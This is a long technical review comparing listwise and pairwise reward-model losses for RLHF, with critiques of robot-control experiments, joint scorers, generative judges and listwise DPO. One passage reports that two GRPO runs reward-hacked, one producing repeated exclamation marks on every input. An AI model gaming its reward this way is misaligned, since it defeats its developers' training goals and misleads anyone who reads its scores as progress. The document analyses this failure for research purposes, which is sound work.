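Both reward models have the same accuracy, but the second moves the policy twice as far. A researcher who compares two losses under PPO with the same β could mistake this for a difference in what the reward models have learned. Rescaling the scores beforehand or comparing policies at equal KL divergence avoids the mistake. The effect of scale also depends on the algorithm. Gao and colleagues expected scale to make almost no difference in their PPO runs, most of which had no KL penalty. Scale does matter in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes, because it subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

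GRPO's normalisation does not remove uneven changes to the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, where the labeller ordered the lower two of three responses by a coin toss, the true scores were evenly spaced. In a GRPO group of those three responses, the true scores give B, the middle one, an advantage of 0, so training does not push its probability up or down. B's advantage is −0.27 with the scores learned using the all-pairs loss and −0.38 with those learned using Plackett-Luce. Both reward models rank the three responses perfectly, but both make the policy less likely to write B than it should be.

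It is unclear whether such distortions noticeably affect policies. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores in each group with evenly spaced ranks, which discards the gaps between scores. After 100 steps, its policy had already matched the final validation reward of ordinary GRPO, and it won 52% of comparisons against GRPO's final policy. If that result holds more widely, developers could remove the distortion in this example by using only the order of the scores, since all three responses are in the right order under either loss.

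## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In simulated control tasks, researchers have trained one policy against a listwise reward model and another against a matched pairwise one. None of the language experiments described so far made this comparison. In the control tasks, a policy steers a robot arm and the simulator records whether it completed the task.

### What simulated tasks can measure

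In a drawer-opening task, the simulator can compute a true reward from how far the drawer is open. Researchers hide this reward from the policy, train it on a reward model learned from preferences, and count how often it opens the drawer. They can also train a second policy on the true reward. If the second policy always succeeds and the first succeeds half the time, the learned reward probably caused the failures.

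A control task is a useful test of a reward model only if success depends on having a good reward, and in some popular benchmarks it doesn't. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour, because policies trained on it can do well even with wrong rewards. They made new recordings in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and checked them by training policies on the true reward and on rewards that were zero, random or reversed. On a box-closing task, the true reward led to 93% success and the wrong ones to less than 1%. The gap was smaller on the sweep-into task, where a reward of zero everywhere still led to 25% success, compared with 79% for the true reward.

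Results from these tasks only partly carry over to language. The labels often come from a program that reads the true reward, and such labels can't show whether people become careless when ranking long lists. The policy is also usually trained from scratch, whereas in RLHF it starts as a competent language model and a KL penalty keeps it close to that model.

Another difference is that in many control studies the reward model has to give a reward to every step, while an ordinary language reward model gives one score to a finished response. The labeller compares short segments of behaviour, and a segment's score is the sum of its steps' rewards, so the labels don't show which steps earned the preference. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard pairwise model gave nearly the same reward to every step in a segment. A loss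 that helps to divide credit among steps might therefore do nothing for an ordinary language reward model.

### Rankings by a vision-language model

The robot experiment by Katkuri and colleagues comes closest to a matched test of the loss. In it, a vision-language model ranks camera images by progress on a task. The tasks were opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. Each run had 200 rounds, and in each round the policy made one attempt of up to 500 steps. For the first 18 rounds, the policy explored without labels. In each of the other 182, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered four queries about images drawn at random from the run's stored attempts. A small image network then learned from all the answers so far, and the policy trained on the network's scores.

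The researchers compared the matched Plackett-Luce and all-pairs arms, which used lists of three, four and five images, with two pairwise baselines. In the simpler baseline, the vision-language model chose the better of two images. In the other, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, the model described both images before choosing, which takes two calls per pair. The table gives the percentage of 20 final attempts that succeeded, averaged over five random seeds, with the standard error of each mean.

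| Reward model | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, lists of 3 | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Plackett-Luce, lists of 4 | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Plackett-Luce, lists of 5 | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| All-pairs, lists of 3 | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| All-pairs, lists of 4 | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| All-pairs, lists of 5 | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |
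| Single pairs | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| True reward | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

Only the first six rows bear on the loss. The researchers compared the two losses at each list length with paired t-tests across the seeds:

| List length | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 (p = 0.436) | −4 (p = 0.836) | −14 (p = 0.307) |
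| 4 | +2 (p = 0.883) | −4 (p = 0.839) | −4 (p = 0.845) |
| 5 | −8 (p = 0.607) | +7 (p = 0.830) | +19 (p = 0.045) |

Positive numbers favour Plackett-Luce. One of the nine differences has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but if the tests were independent, nine tests with no real differences would produce at least one such result 37% of the time. After the Holm correction, which allows for the number of tests, the p-value is 0.405. The difference also comes more from a bad result for all-pairs than from a good one for Plackett-Luce. With lists of five, all-pairs scored 7%, down from 36% and 45% with shorter lists, and Plackett-Luce scored 26%, below the 38% for single pairs.

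Averaged over all nine comparisons, the success rate was 52% with Plackett-Luce and 54% with all-pairs. Treating the 45 matched runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −12 to +9 points. A very large average advantage for either loss on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily miss an advantage of five points. In a single comparison with five seeds and a typical spread between runs, the difference would have to be about 44 points to be statistically significant.

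The spread in success rates comes from the training itself. The five Door Close policies trained with the all-pairs loss and lists of five succeeded in 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% of their attempts. Even with the true reward, one Drawer Open policy succeeded in only 45% of its attempts.

The two arms may also differ in more than the loss. In the published pseudocode, the all-pairs arm stores every implied pair as a separate example, and both arms use a batch size of 40. If the code draws its batches from these stored examples, one pass over the data at the end of a run with lists of five takes about 146 updates for all-pairs and 15 for Plackett-Luce. Pairs from one ranking could also end up in both the training and validation data, which would make it harder to tell when to stop training. InstructGPT's developers had a similar problem when they shuffled the comparisons from a ranking. The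 results here don't show any harm from this, since all-pairs with lists of five did well on Drawer Open.

### What the abstract claims

According to the abstract, Plackett-Luce reward models can train policies "as effectively as" the pairwise and all-pairs alternatives. The tests found no reliable difference, which is a weaker result because, with five seeds, they would usually miss a moderate difference between the losses.

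It also reports that in every task at least one Plackett-Luce list length does about as well as the other methods or better. This comparison gives Plackett-Luce three chances to do well and each pairwise baseline only one. If three methods are equally good, the best of their results will on average be about 0.85 standard errors above their shared mean by luck alone. On Door Close that is 11 to 16 points, and the best Plackett-Luce result, 54%, beats the pairwise baselines by 15 points. On Drawer Open, none of the three list lengths matched either pairwise baseline.

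The abstract also claims that either Plackett-Luce or all-pairs had the highest average among the preference-based methods in two of the three tasks. This is correct, but each loss had the highest average in one of them, so the result is not evidence for Plackett-Luce over all-pairs. The paper's conclusion is more careful, stating that neither the ranking size nor the loss has a universal advantage.

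### More images for the same number of queries

The comparison between lists and single pairs matches the number of queries but not the number of images. With four queries per round, the vision-language model saw 8 images in the pairwise arm and 12, 16 or 20 in the list arms. By the count used earlier for equally good items, a ranking of five is worth 5.4 separate pairs. If lists had performed better, the extra images could have been the reason.

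Single pairs averaged 55% over the three tasks, slightly above both list losses. The pairwise arm may already have had enough labels, and something else may have held the policies back, such as mistakes that the vision-language model makes in every format. Rankings may also have been less accurate than single choices, since the prompt required a complete order even when the differences were subtle. The noise is also large enough to hide a real benefit from lists.

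A smaller experiment on Drawer Open used only one ranking of three images per round for labels. Over five seeds, Plackett-Luce averaged 49% and all-pairs 55%. The individual scores were 0, 65, 15, 85 and 80% for Plackett-Luce and 0, 95, 100, 0 and 80% for all-pairs, so the six-point gap means little. Katkuri and colleagues point out that Plackett-Luce matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds with an eighth of the calls. But Plackett-Luce averaged 49% against 92% for RL-VLM-F, and when results vary this much, even a clearly worse method can win on some seeds.

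Choosing better images had a much larger effect than changing the loss. The researchers kept one ranking of three images per round but drew the images from different stages of the task instead of at random. Success with Plackett-Luce rose from 27% to 93% over three seeds. With so few seeds, even this gain is only borderline significant by a paired t-test (p ≈ 0.05), but it agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding for text that the choice of responses could make a reward model useful or nearly useless. Developers can also choose varied images for pairwise comparisons.

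The tasks were a selective sample. The researchers needed several trials and camera positions to find tasks that the vision-language model could judge, and the model struggled with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test.

### A full ranking against a top choice

An older experiment did find a clear advantage for rankings, but over a different baseline. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used two simulated tasks, driving a car down a highway (Driver) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The researchers fixed the true weights and had an algorithm estimate them from a simulated person's answers to 25 queries.

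Each query offered three or five trajectories. In one condition the algorithm received only the best choice, and in the other it received the full ranking, which it modeled with the Plackett-Luce model. After each answer it updated its estimate of the weights and generated new trajectories to make the next answer as informative as possible. The researchers repeated each condition eight times and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

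Full rankings brought the estimate closer to the truth in both tasks, with three options and with five. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, so a person could have watched two fewer trajectories per query for the same result.

The experiment compares a full ranking with a top choice from the same list, not with pairs, so it shows how much is lost by discarding the order below first place. A large gap is unsurprising because, by the earlier count, the best of five is worth only 1.6 pairs, less than a third of a full ranking. That count is a rough guide here, since the algorithm chose its options deliberately, but the full ranking should almost certainly do better when the person answers consistently.

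The outcome measure was also the accuracy of the reward, not the success of a policy. Palan and colleagues did train policies for a real robot arm in a separate study with 15 people, but the participants chose between pairs, and the baseline was learning from demonstrations alone.

### Ranked lists built from pairwise answers

Choi and colleagues changed which segments the labeller compared, but kept the kind and number of answers fixed. In the usual method, the labeller compares two new segments each time and either picks the better one or declares a tie. In their method, LiRE, the labeller places each new segment in a growing ranked list. She compares it with a segment from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it has a place. If she declares a tie, the new segment joins the group of the segment it tied with.

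A new list starts after every 100 answers. On average, 100 answers are enough to place about 47 segments in a list, whereas 100 comparisons of separate pairs would cover 200 segments. But the finished list implies an order or a tie for every pair of segments in it, about 11 pairs per answer, and the reward model trains on all of them.

The labels came from the true reward, with a tie whenever two segments of 25 steps differed by less than 12.5 points out of a possible 250. An offline algorithm then trained the policies on recorded behaviour, without any new attempts at the task. With 500 answers, LiRE's policies succeeded 75% of the time on average over eight Meta-World tasks, and those of the standard pairwise method 40%. With 1,000 answers the figures were 83% and 44%. (These averages and those below come from the published results for each task, which cover six seeds.)

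Much of that gap does not come from the list. LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear one, in which the probability that A beats B is r_A / (r_A + r_B), where r is a segment's total reward and always positive. For whole segments this is Bradley-Terry with r = exp(s), so the policy in effect trains on the exponential of the usual score. That widens the gaps among the best segments. The researchers tested the two changes separately with 500 answers, and also tried training the reward model for longer:

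| Training data | Bradley-Terry, 300 passes | Bradley-Terry, 5,000 passes | Linear formula, 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 40.4% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| All pairs from ranked lists | 45.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The first column is the fairest comparison with an ordinary reward model. In it, using a list adds only about 5 points, compared with about 21 with the linear formula and about 18 with longer Bradley-Terry training. The 5-point figure may be too low, because after 300 passes neither Bradley-Terry model had learned much on some tasks. On sweep-into, for example, both led to 25% success, the same as a reward of zero.

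The larger figures may be too high, because training on lists probably involved more updates. The batch size was 512, so 500 separate pairs fit into one batch, and 300 passes over them make 300 updates. The lists imply about 5,700 pairs, so the same number of passes makes roughly 3,400 updates if the code draws batches in the usual way. In the longer run, separate pairs get 5,000 updates and reach 56.7%, compared with 45.9% for lists after roughly 3,400. To measure the effect of the lists, a study would have to give both methods the same number of updates or train each until it stops improving.

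The effect of the implied pairs is harder to isolate. An implied pair adds no information about the order, but it pushes the learned rewards of its two segments further apart. Choi and colleagues argue that this teaches the model how strong each preference is. In the box-closing task, the correlation between learned and true rewards of the training segments was 0.76 with separate pairs and 0.85 with lists, both under Bradley-Terry.

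The gain may also come from the choice of questions. As a segment nears its place in the list, the labeller compares it with others of similar quality, while two random segments often differ so much that the answer is obvious. With error-free labels, the close comparisons can teach the model more. The earlier count of how many separate pairs a ranking is worth leaves out this effect. By that count, a list of 47 segments equals only 68 pairs under the all-pairs loss, fewer than the 100 answers it took to build. Training a reward model on just the answers given during sorting, without the implied pairs, would separate the two explanations, but Choi and colleagues don't report such a model.

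The pairwise loss did better than a listwise loss on the same lists, with 75% success against 67% at 500 answers and 83% against 70% at 1,000. At 500 answers, almost the entire gap comes from one task, in which the arm has to reach over a wall to press a button. Without that task, both losses average 74%. The listwise loss assigned evenly spaced target scores to the ranks and trained the model to match the resulting probabilities that each segment comes first, for ten segments at a time. This differs from the Plackett-Luce loss on the full ranking, so the result is evidence against the listwise loss tested and only indirectly against Plackett-Luce.

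Other groups' results suggest smaller gains for the whole method. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared LiRE with the standard pairwise method on eight tasks, six of them from the original study, with five seeds. LiRE averaged 54% against 45% with 100 answers, and 56% against 42% with 200. These gains of 9 and 14 points include the effect of the linear formula. LiRE did worse than the pairwise method on the two easiest tasks.

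The pairwise baseline's scores also vary between research groups. When *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reran it on the original recordings with 500 answers, it averaged 49% instead of 40%, and it scored 79% instead of 51% on the lever-pulling task. The 9-point difference in the average is larger than the 5 points gained by using lists with Bradley-Terry in the original study.

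LiRE also helped in a small test with human answers. One of its developers gave 200 answers by each method for a button-pressing task. Under Bradley-Terry, policies trained on separate pairs succeeded 38% of the time and those trained on lists 78%. This effect is far bigger than in the simulated-label experiments, but it comes from one task and one labeller, who knew the purpose of the study. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of separate pairs with the same linear formula, even though one sorting error can put a segment in the wrong half of the list and make many implied pairs wrong.

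Long lists like LiRE's would be hard to build for language models. All the segments in a control task serve the same goal, so any of them can go in the same list, but people can rank responses meaningfully only if they answer the same prompt. A list as long as LiRE's would therefore need about 47 responses to each prompt. With four responses, the same sorting procedure takes up to five answers and implies six pairs, or 1.2 pairs per answer, compared with 11 for LiRE's lists.

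## Reward models that read all the responses together

The reward models in the robot experiments scored one image or one segment at a time. A joint scorer can instead judge each response partly by comparing it with the others. Yang and colleagues tested joint scoring on vision-language models that answer questions about images and videos, then used it to train policies.

### How a joint scorer works

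Yang and colleagues' model reads the prompt and all the responses as one sequence, from left to right. At the end of each response, a small two-layer network turns the model's internal state into a score. Training applies the top-choice loss to the group's scores.

When a reward model reads four responses in order and scores each one as it goes, only the last is compared with all the others. On average, the model has read 1.5 of the other three responses when it scores one. If the fourth response contains a correct calculation that exposes a mistake in the first, the model can't lower the first response's score and can only give the fourth a higher one.

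The scores therefore depend on the order of the responses. Shuffling the order during training, as the researchers did, doesn't guarantee the same scores in every order. A developer could average the scores over several orders, but each order takes another pass through the model.

Extra passes would use up the design's main practical advantage, speed. If the prompt has P tokens and each of N responses has R tokens, separate scoring processes N(P + R) tokens and joint scoring processes P + NR. With a video prompt of 12,000 tokens and four responses of 100 tokens each, separate scoring processes 48,400 tokens and joint scoring 12,400, a 3.9-fold difference. With a text prompt of 200 tokens and four responses of 500 tokens each, the difference is only 1.3-fold. Measured speedups follow this pattern, with joint scoring of four responses up to 3.9 times as fast on videos and about twice as fast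 on images. A separate scorer can avoid much of the extra work by storing its computations for the prompt and reusing them for each response.

### Scores that only make sense within a group

The top-choice loss doesn't change if the model adds the same amount to every score in a group. If the model scores each response separately, that amount can depend only on the prompt. A joint scorer reads the first response before it gives any score, so the amount can depend on that response too.

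Suppose labellers prefer B to A with odds of 3 to 1, so the two scores should be 1.10 apart. When A comes first, a joint scorer can give A a score of 0 and B a score of 1.10. When B comes first, it can give B 0 and A −1.10. Both sets of scores fit the judgments perfectly, yet the first response always gets 0. A real model is unlikely to be this extreme, but the loss does not prevent it.

PPO often samples one response per prompt, and this model would give every such response a reward of 0. Sampling a group of responses for PPO doesn't fully solve the problem, because the value function has to predict the reward without information about which response will come first in the group. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward. In the example, B's reward is 0.55 above the mean and A's is 0.55 below it, whichever response comes first.

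A joint scorer's average score is a poor way to monitor training. The loss doesn't fix the level of the scores from one group to the next, so the average could rise without any improvement in the responses. Yang and colleagues plot the reward on validation prompts during GRPO and treat the joint scorer's steady rise as a sign that training is going well. With a separate scorer and a fixed set of validation prompts, a change in the average at least reflects a change in the responses, though not necessarily in their quality.

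### Accuracy on two base models

To compare joint with separate scoring, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 73,000 preference samples, starting from either Molmo2-4B or Qwen3-VL-4B, two vision-language models with about 4 billion parameters each. They trained the joint scorer with the top-choice loss and the separate scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss. Guessing would score 50% on the first four benchmarks in the table, which contain pairs of responses, and 25% on the last two, where the model must pick the best of four.

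| Benchmark | Molmo2: joint | Molmo2: separate | Qwen3-VL: joint | Qwen3-VL: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (images) | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench (videos) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
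| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | **64.8** | 54.0 | **65.1** | 63.0 |

The joint scorer leads by 10.8 points with Molmo2 as the base model but by only 2.1 with Qwen3-VL, where the separate scorer does better on all three sets of image pairs. The joint scorer's lead is clearest in choosing the best of four responses, at 7 to 11 points with both base models. It also trained on this task whenever a sample had more than two responses.

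The large gap on Molmo2 is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Molmo2 averaged 59.7% without any reward training, when prompted to compare the responses in pairs, but the separate scorer built from it averaged only 54.0%. On MM-RLHF RewardBench, separate scorers trained with the same recipe reached 88.8% accuracy when built from Qwen3-VL but only 64.7% when built from Molmo2. These results suggest a problem in training the Molmo2 version, such as an unsuitable learning rate. The researchers had also chosen the scoring network and the way of reading out the internal state by testing variants of the joint scorer, so those choices may have suited it better than the separate scorer.

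The Qwen3-VL comparison has a different problem. The joint scorer's figures nearly match those in the paper's main results, with five of the six identical and the sixth 0.3 points apart, so they probably come from the same model. The paper describes 436,000 training samples for its main results and 73,000 for this comparison. If the joint scorer in both tables trained on the larger set, it had six times as much data as the separate scorer, which could easily account for its 2.1-point lead. On Molmo2, moving from the smaller set to the larger one raised the joint scorer's average from 64.8% to 71.2%.

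### The missing arm

Even with equal data and a well-tuned baseline, the comparison would still mix the effect of joint reading with that of the loss. The results for Molmo2 show which combinations the researchers tested:

| | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs | Top-choice loss on lists | Plackett-Luce loss on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 54.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Joint scoring | not tested | 64.8 | 63.8 |

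The most useful missing comparison is a model that scores each response separately but is trained with the top-choice loss on the same lists. If it came close to 64.8%, the gain would come from how the model trains on lists. If it stayed near 54.0%, reading the responses together would be the likelier cause.

The amount of information in the labels can't explain much of the gap, because choosing the best of four responses provides only as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons. Batching might matter more. Training made three passes over the data, and the top-choice loss keeps all the responses to a prompt in one update. The paper doesn't specify how the longer lists were converted into pairs for the separate scorer. If it trained on several shuffled pairs from each list, it could have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did after a single pass. If it used only one pair from each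 list, it trained on fewer responses than the joint scorer.

A second test would be to train both kinds of scorer only on prompts with two responses. The top-choice and Bradley-Terry losses are then identical, so any difference between the scorers would have to come from reading the responses together.

Meta used a similar format for Llama 3's reward model in 2024. Its training samples had two or three ranked responses, because annotators sometimes edited the better of two responses to improve it further. The developers put the prompt and all its responses in one row, in random order. They describe this as an approximation to scoring each response in its own row, and report that it made training more efficient without losing accuracy, but they don't report a gain in accuracy. Although their data and base model were different, the lack of a reported gain is some reason to doubt that reading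 responses together adds 10 points by itself.

### Top choice against Plackett-Luce

The comparison of losses is better controlled than the comparison of scorers, because it uses two joint scorers built from Molmo2 with the same data and settings. The model trained with the top-choice loss averaged 64.8%, and the one trained with the Plackett-Luce loss averaged 63.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to identify the best response works better than learning the complete order.

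The results for each benchmark don't support such a general conclusion:

| Benchmark | Top-choice | Plackett-Luce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 55.9 | −6.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 72.3 | −1.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8 | 88.2 | −0.6 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 67.5 | +3.2 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5 | 51.7 | −0.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1 | 47.3 | +0.2 |

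VL-RewardBench accounts for the whole gap between Plackett-Luce and top-choice. Without it, Plackett-Luce averages 65.4% and top-choice 65.3%. Scores on that benchmark are also sensitive to details unrelated to rankings. Changing only the activation function in the small scoring network produced scores from 59.6% to 69.1%, and the version that scored highest there had the lowest overall average.

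Plackett-Luce gained nothing overall, which is slightly surprising because a full ranking of four responses carries more than twice as much information as the top choice alone. One reason may be that the two losses differ only on samples with more than two responses, which make up about a third of the full training set. Another may be errors in the lower ranks, which the top-choice loss ignores. Nearly three quarters of the longer lists in the full set come from Nectar and VLFeedback, two datasets ranked by language models.

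### Policies trained with a joint scorer

Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B as a policy on open-ended questions about images and videos, sampling four responses to each prompt. They compared the resulting policies on three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge:

| Policy | WildVision (win rate) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
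| Trained with the separate scorer | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Trained with the joint scorer | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

On WildVision, the policy trained with the joint scorer gained 5.6 points, and the one trained with the separate scorer gained 1.2. The paper also reports that the joint scorer's policy kept its performance on 24 standard benchmarks, while the other policy declined on several.

These figures come from runs with different training settings. The researchers tried four configurations with the separate scorer and reported the most stable one. Two of the four used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The other two trained all the language model's weights, as the joint scorer's run did.

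| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | all | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2 |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8 (reported run) |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | repeated exclamation marks on every input |
| Separate | all | 0.000005 | 0.02 | hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
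| Separate | all | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4 |

Two of the four runs with a separate scorer showed reward hacking, an extreme form of overoptimisation. The researchers conclude that absolute scores from a separate scorer make GRPO unstable and that the joint scorer avoids this instability entirely.

But both of those runs had a KL penalty less than half as strong as the joint scorer's. GRPO normally removes differences in reward scale, so the KL coefficients can be roughly compared. The only separate-scorer run with a stronger penalty also had a learning rate ten times lower than the joint scorer's, and it may have learned too little. No run used the separate scorer with the settings that worked for the joint one. The learning rate does count in the joint scorer's favour, because its policy took larger steps than any of the others without collapsing.

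The paper reports only one configuration for the joint scorer. If the joint scorer failed in half of all runs, as the separate scorer did, a single run would still have a 50% chance of looking stable. The paper also doesn't report whether the two reward models had the same training data, so they may have differed in accuracy for reasons unrelated to joint reading. If the 73,000-sample versions were used, average accuracy was 64.8% for the joint scorer and 54.0% for the separate one. The gap would be wider if only the joint scorer had trained on the full set.

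Yang and colleagues attribute the better policy to a comparative reward, which contrasts the responses instead of giving each an absolute score. But GRPO already makes separate scores comparative by subtracting the group's mean. A joint scorer can improve on this only if reading the other responses makes the gaps between scores more accurate. For example, it might detect that one response describes an object that the others leave out. If all four responses share the same flaw, however, neither design trains the policy to avoid it.

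### Judges that write out their comparisons

A language model can also compare responses in writing and then score each one. These generative judges can read one response, two, or a longer list at a time, often without training on preferences.

Reading all the responses together takes fewer model calls than comparing them in pairs, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked 13 prompted models and generative reward models to find the best of four responses, either by comparing all six pairs or by reading the four together. Compared with the pairwise method, reading them together changed accuracy by a median of −1.2 points on images and +0.2 on videos. The change was much larger for some models. On images, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 6.7 points, while R1-Reward, a generative reward model, lost 18.8.

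The effect on policies was the subject of an experiment by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the policy trained with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from real chat users. For each prompt the policy wrote eight responses, which the judge scored in one of four ways:

- one at a time
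- in pairs with a "pivot", a randomly chosen response that it compared with each of the others
- in all possible pairs
- in all possible groups of three

In both pairwise methods, the judge read each pair in both orders. Each response's reward was its average score over all the comparisons it appeared in.

The table shows how often other language models preferred the policy's answers to those of a reference model. The count of judgments assumes that the judge read each group of three once.

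| Judge reads | Judgments per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One response | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with a pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

All pairs beat single responses on every measure. Groups of three did better than pairs on the hard prompts but not on the other two measures. The margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1 point for hard prompts and 1.5 for creative writing, and they don't include differences between training runs.

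Each response's reward averages 14 scores when the judge reads all pairs and 21 when it reads all groups of three, but a judge that reads responses one at a time gives each only one score. Averaging removes some of the judge's random errors even if comparing responses doesn't help. A fairer test would have the single-response judge score each response 14 times. The amount of reading also rises faster than the number of judgments. The judge reads 112 responses per prompt for all pairs and 168 for all groups of three, compared with 8 when it reads them one at a time.

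Comparing responses also does not always work better than using an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 43.0 on AlpacaEval, close to the 43.9 for all pairs, but did worse on both parts of Arena Hard (6.0 and 8.4). A policy trained with Athene-RM-8B, another ordinary reward model, had the best creative writing score, 15.8, but did worse on the other two measures.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, come closer to isolating the effect of reading two responses together. They trained several reward models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 preference pairs and averaged each model's accuracy over two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6%. Their own judge, which writes a critique of a single response before scoring it, scored 77.1%, and a judge that reads both responses scored 77.7%. Most of the improvement over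 the Bradley-Terry model therefore didn't require reading the responses together. However, the two judges were trained with different methods, and each scored higher than the other on one of the benchmarks.

Averaging repeated scores also helped on its own. When the single-response judge scored each response eight times, its average over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, partly because ties became rarer. This is further reason to suspect that some of the benefit of using all pairs in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment came from repeated scoring.

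Reinforcement learning with Song and colleagues' single-response judge as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. With four scores per response, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than for policies trained with two pairwise judges, RRM and RM-R1. Those judges had learned from different data, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed solely to whether a judge reads one response or two at a time. The difference in computation is easier to interpret. For eight responses, RRM made 32 comparisons, while the single-response judge made 8 evaluations. Scoring took 210 seconds per training step with the single-response judge and 560 seconds with RM-R1.

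Song and colleagues object to listwise judges because a response's score can shift when the other candidates change. GRPO removes any shift that affects the whole group equally, so the objection matters mainly when the gaps between scores change. Song and colleagues also note that developers have reduced the number of pairwise judgments by using knockout tournaments or a single reference response, without measuring how much this lowers performance. Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the loss, since their pivot method used a quarter as many judgments as comparing all pairs and scored 0.8 to 2.9 points lower.

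Another way to make comparison cheaper is to process each response separately and compare only the results. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, did this for a model that generates driving videos. A large image network turns each picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers, and a small network then compares two such lists in both orders. If the small network's outputs are s_AB and s_BA, the preference is

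P(A beats B) = σ((s_AB − s_BA) / 2)

The probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A always add up to 1, so the order of presentation can't affect the result. With 16 candidate videos, the large network processes each vehicle picture once, and only the small network runs for all 120 pairs. A video's reward for each vehicle is the share of the other 15 videos that it beats with more than 85% confidence, and its overall reward is a weighted average over vehicles.

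The training data came in ranked groups of three videos, made by giving the video model progressively less guidance. Zhang and colleagues split each group into its three pairs, so the reward model combines ranked data and joint scoring with a pairwise loss. A text version would avoid the order effects of Yang and colleagues' design, but it would have to compress each response before comparing it, so it might miss a contradiction between two sentences that a model reading the full responses together could catch.

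## Policies trained directly on rankings

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on rankings directly. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the score:

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant for the prompt

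The constant cancels in any loss that depends only on differences between scores, so the first term can stand in for the reward. Call that term t_k for the response in place k. The Plackett-Luce loss then becomes

L(Plackett-Luce DPO) = the sum, for k = 1 to K−1, of log(exp(t_k) + … + exp(t_K)) − t_k

and the all-pairs loss changes in the same way. Every t is zero when training starts, and it rises only if the policy becomes more likely to write that response. Researchers can therefore compare the two losses on the same lists without fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning for each.

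### The LiPO experiments

The original DPO paper derived the Plackett-Luce version but didn't test it. Liu and colleagues tested it in LiPO, which is still the most useful controlled study. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to give helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue dataset (HH). Each list had eight responses from the starting model, ordered by a reward model's average win probabilities, as described earlier. All the losses used the same lists, learning rate and β.

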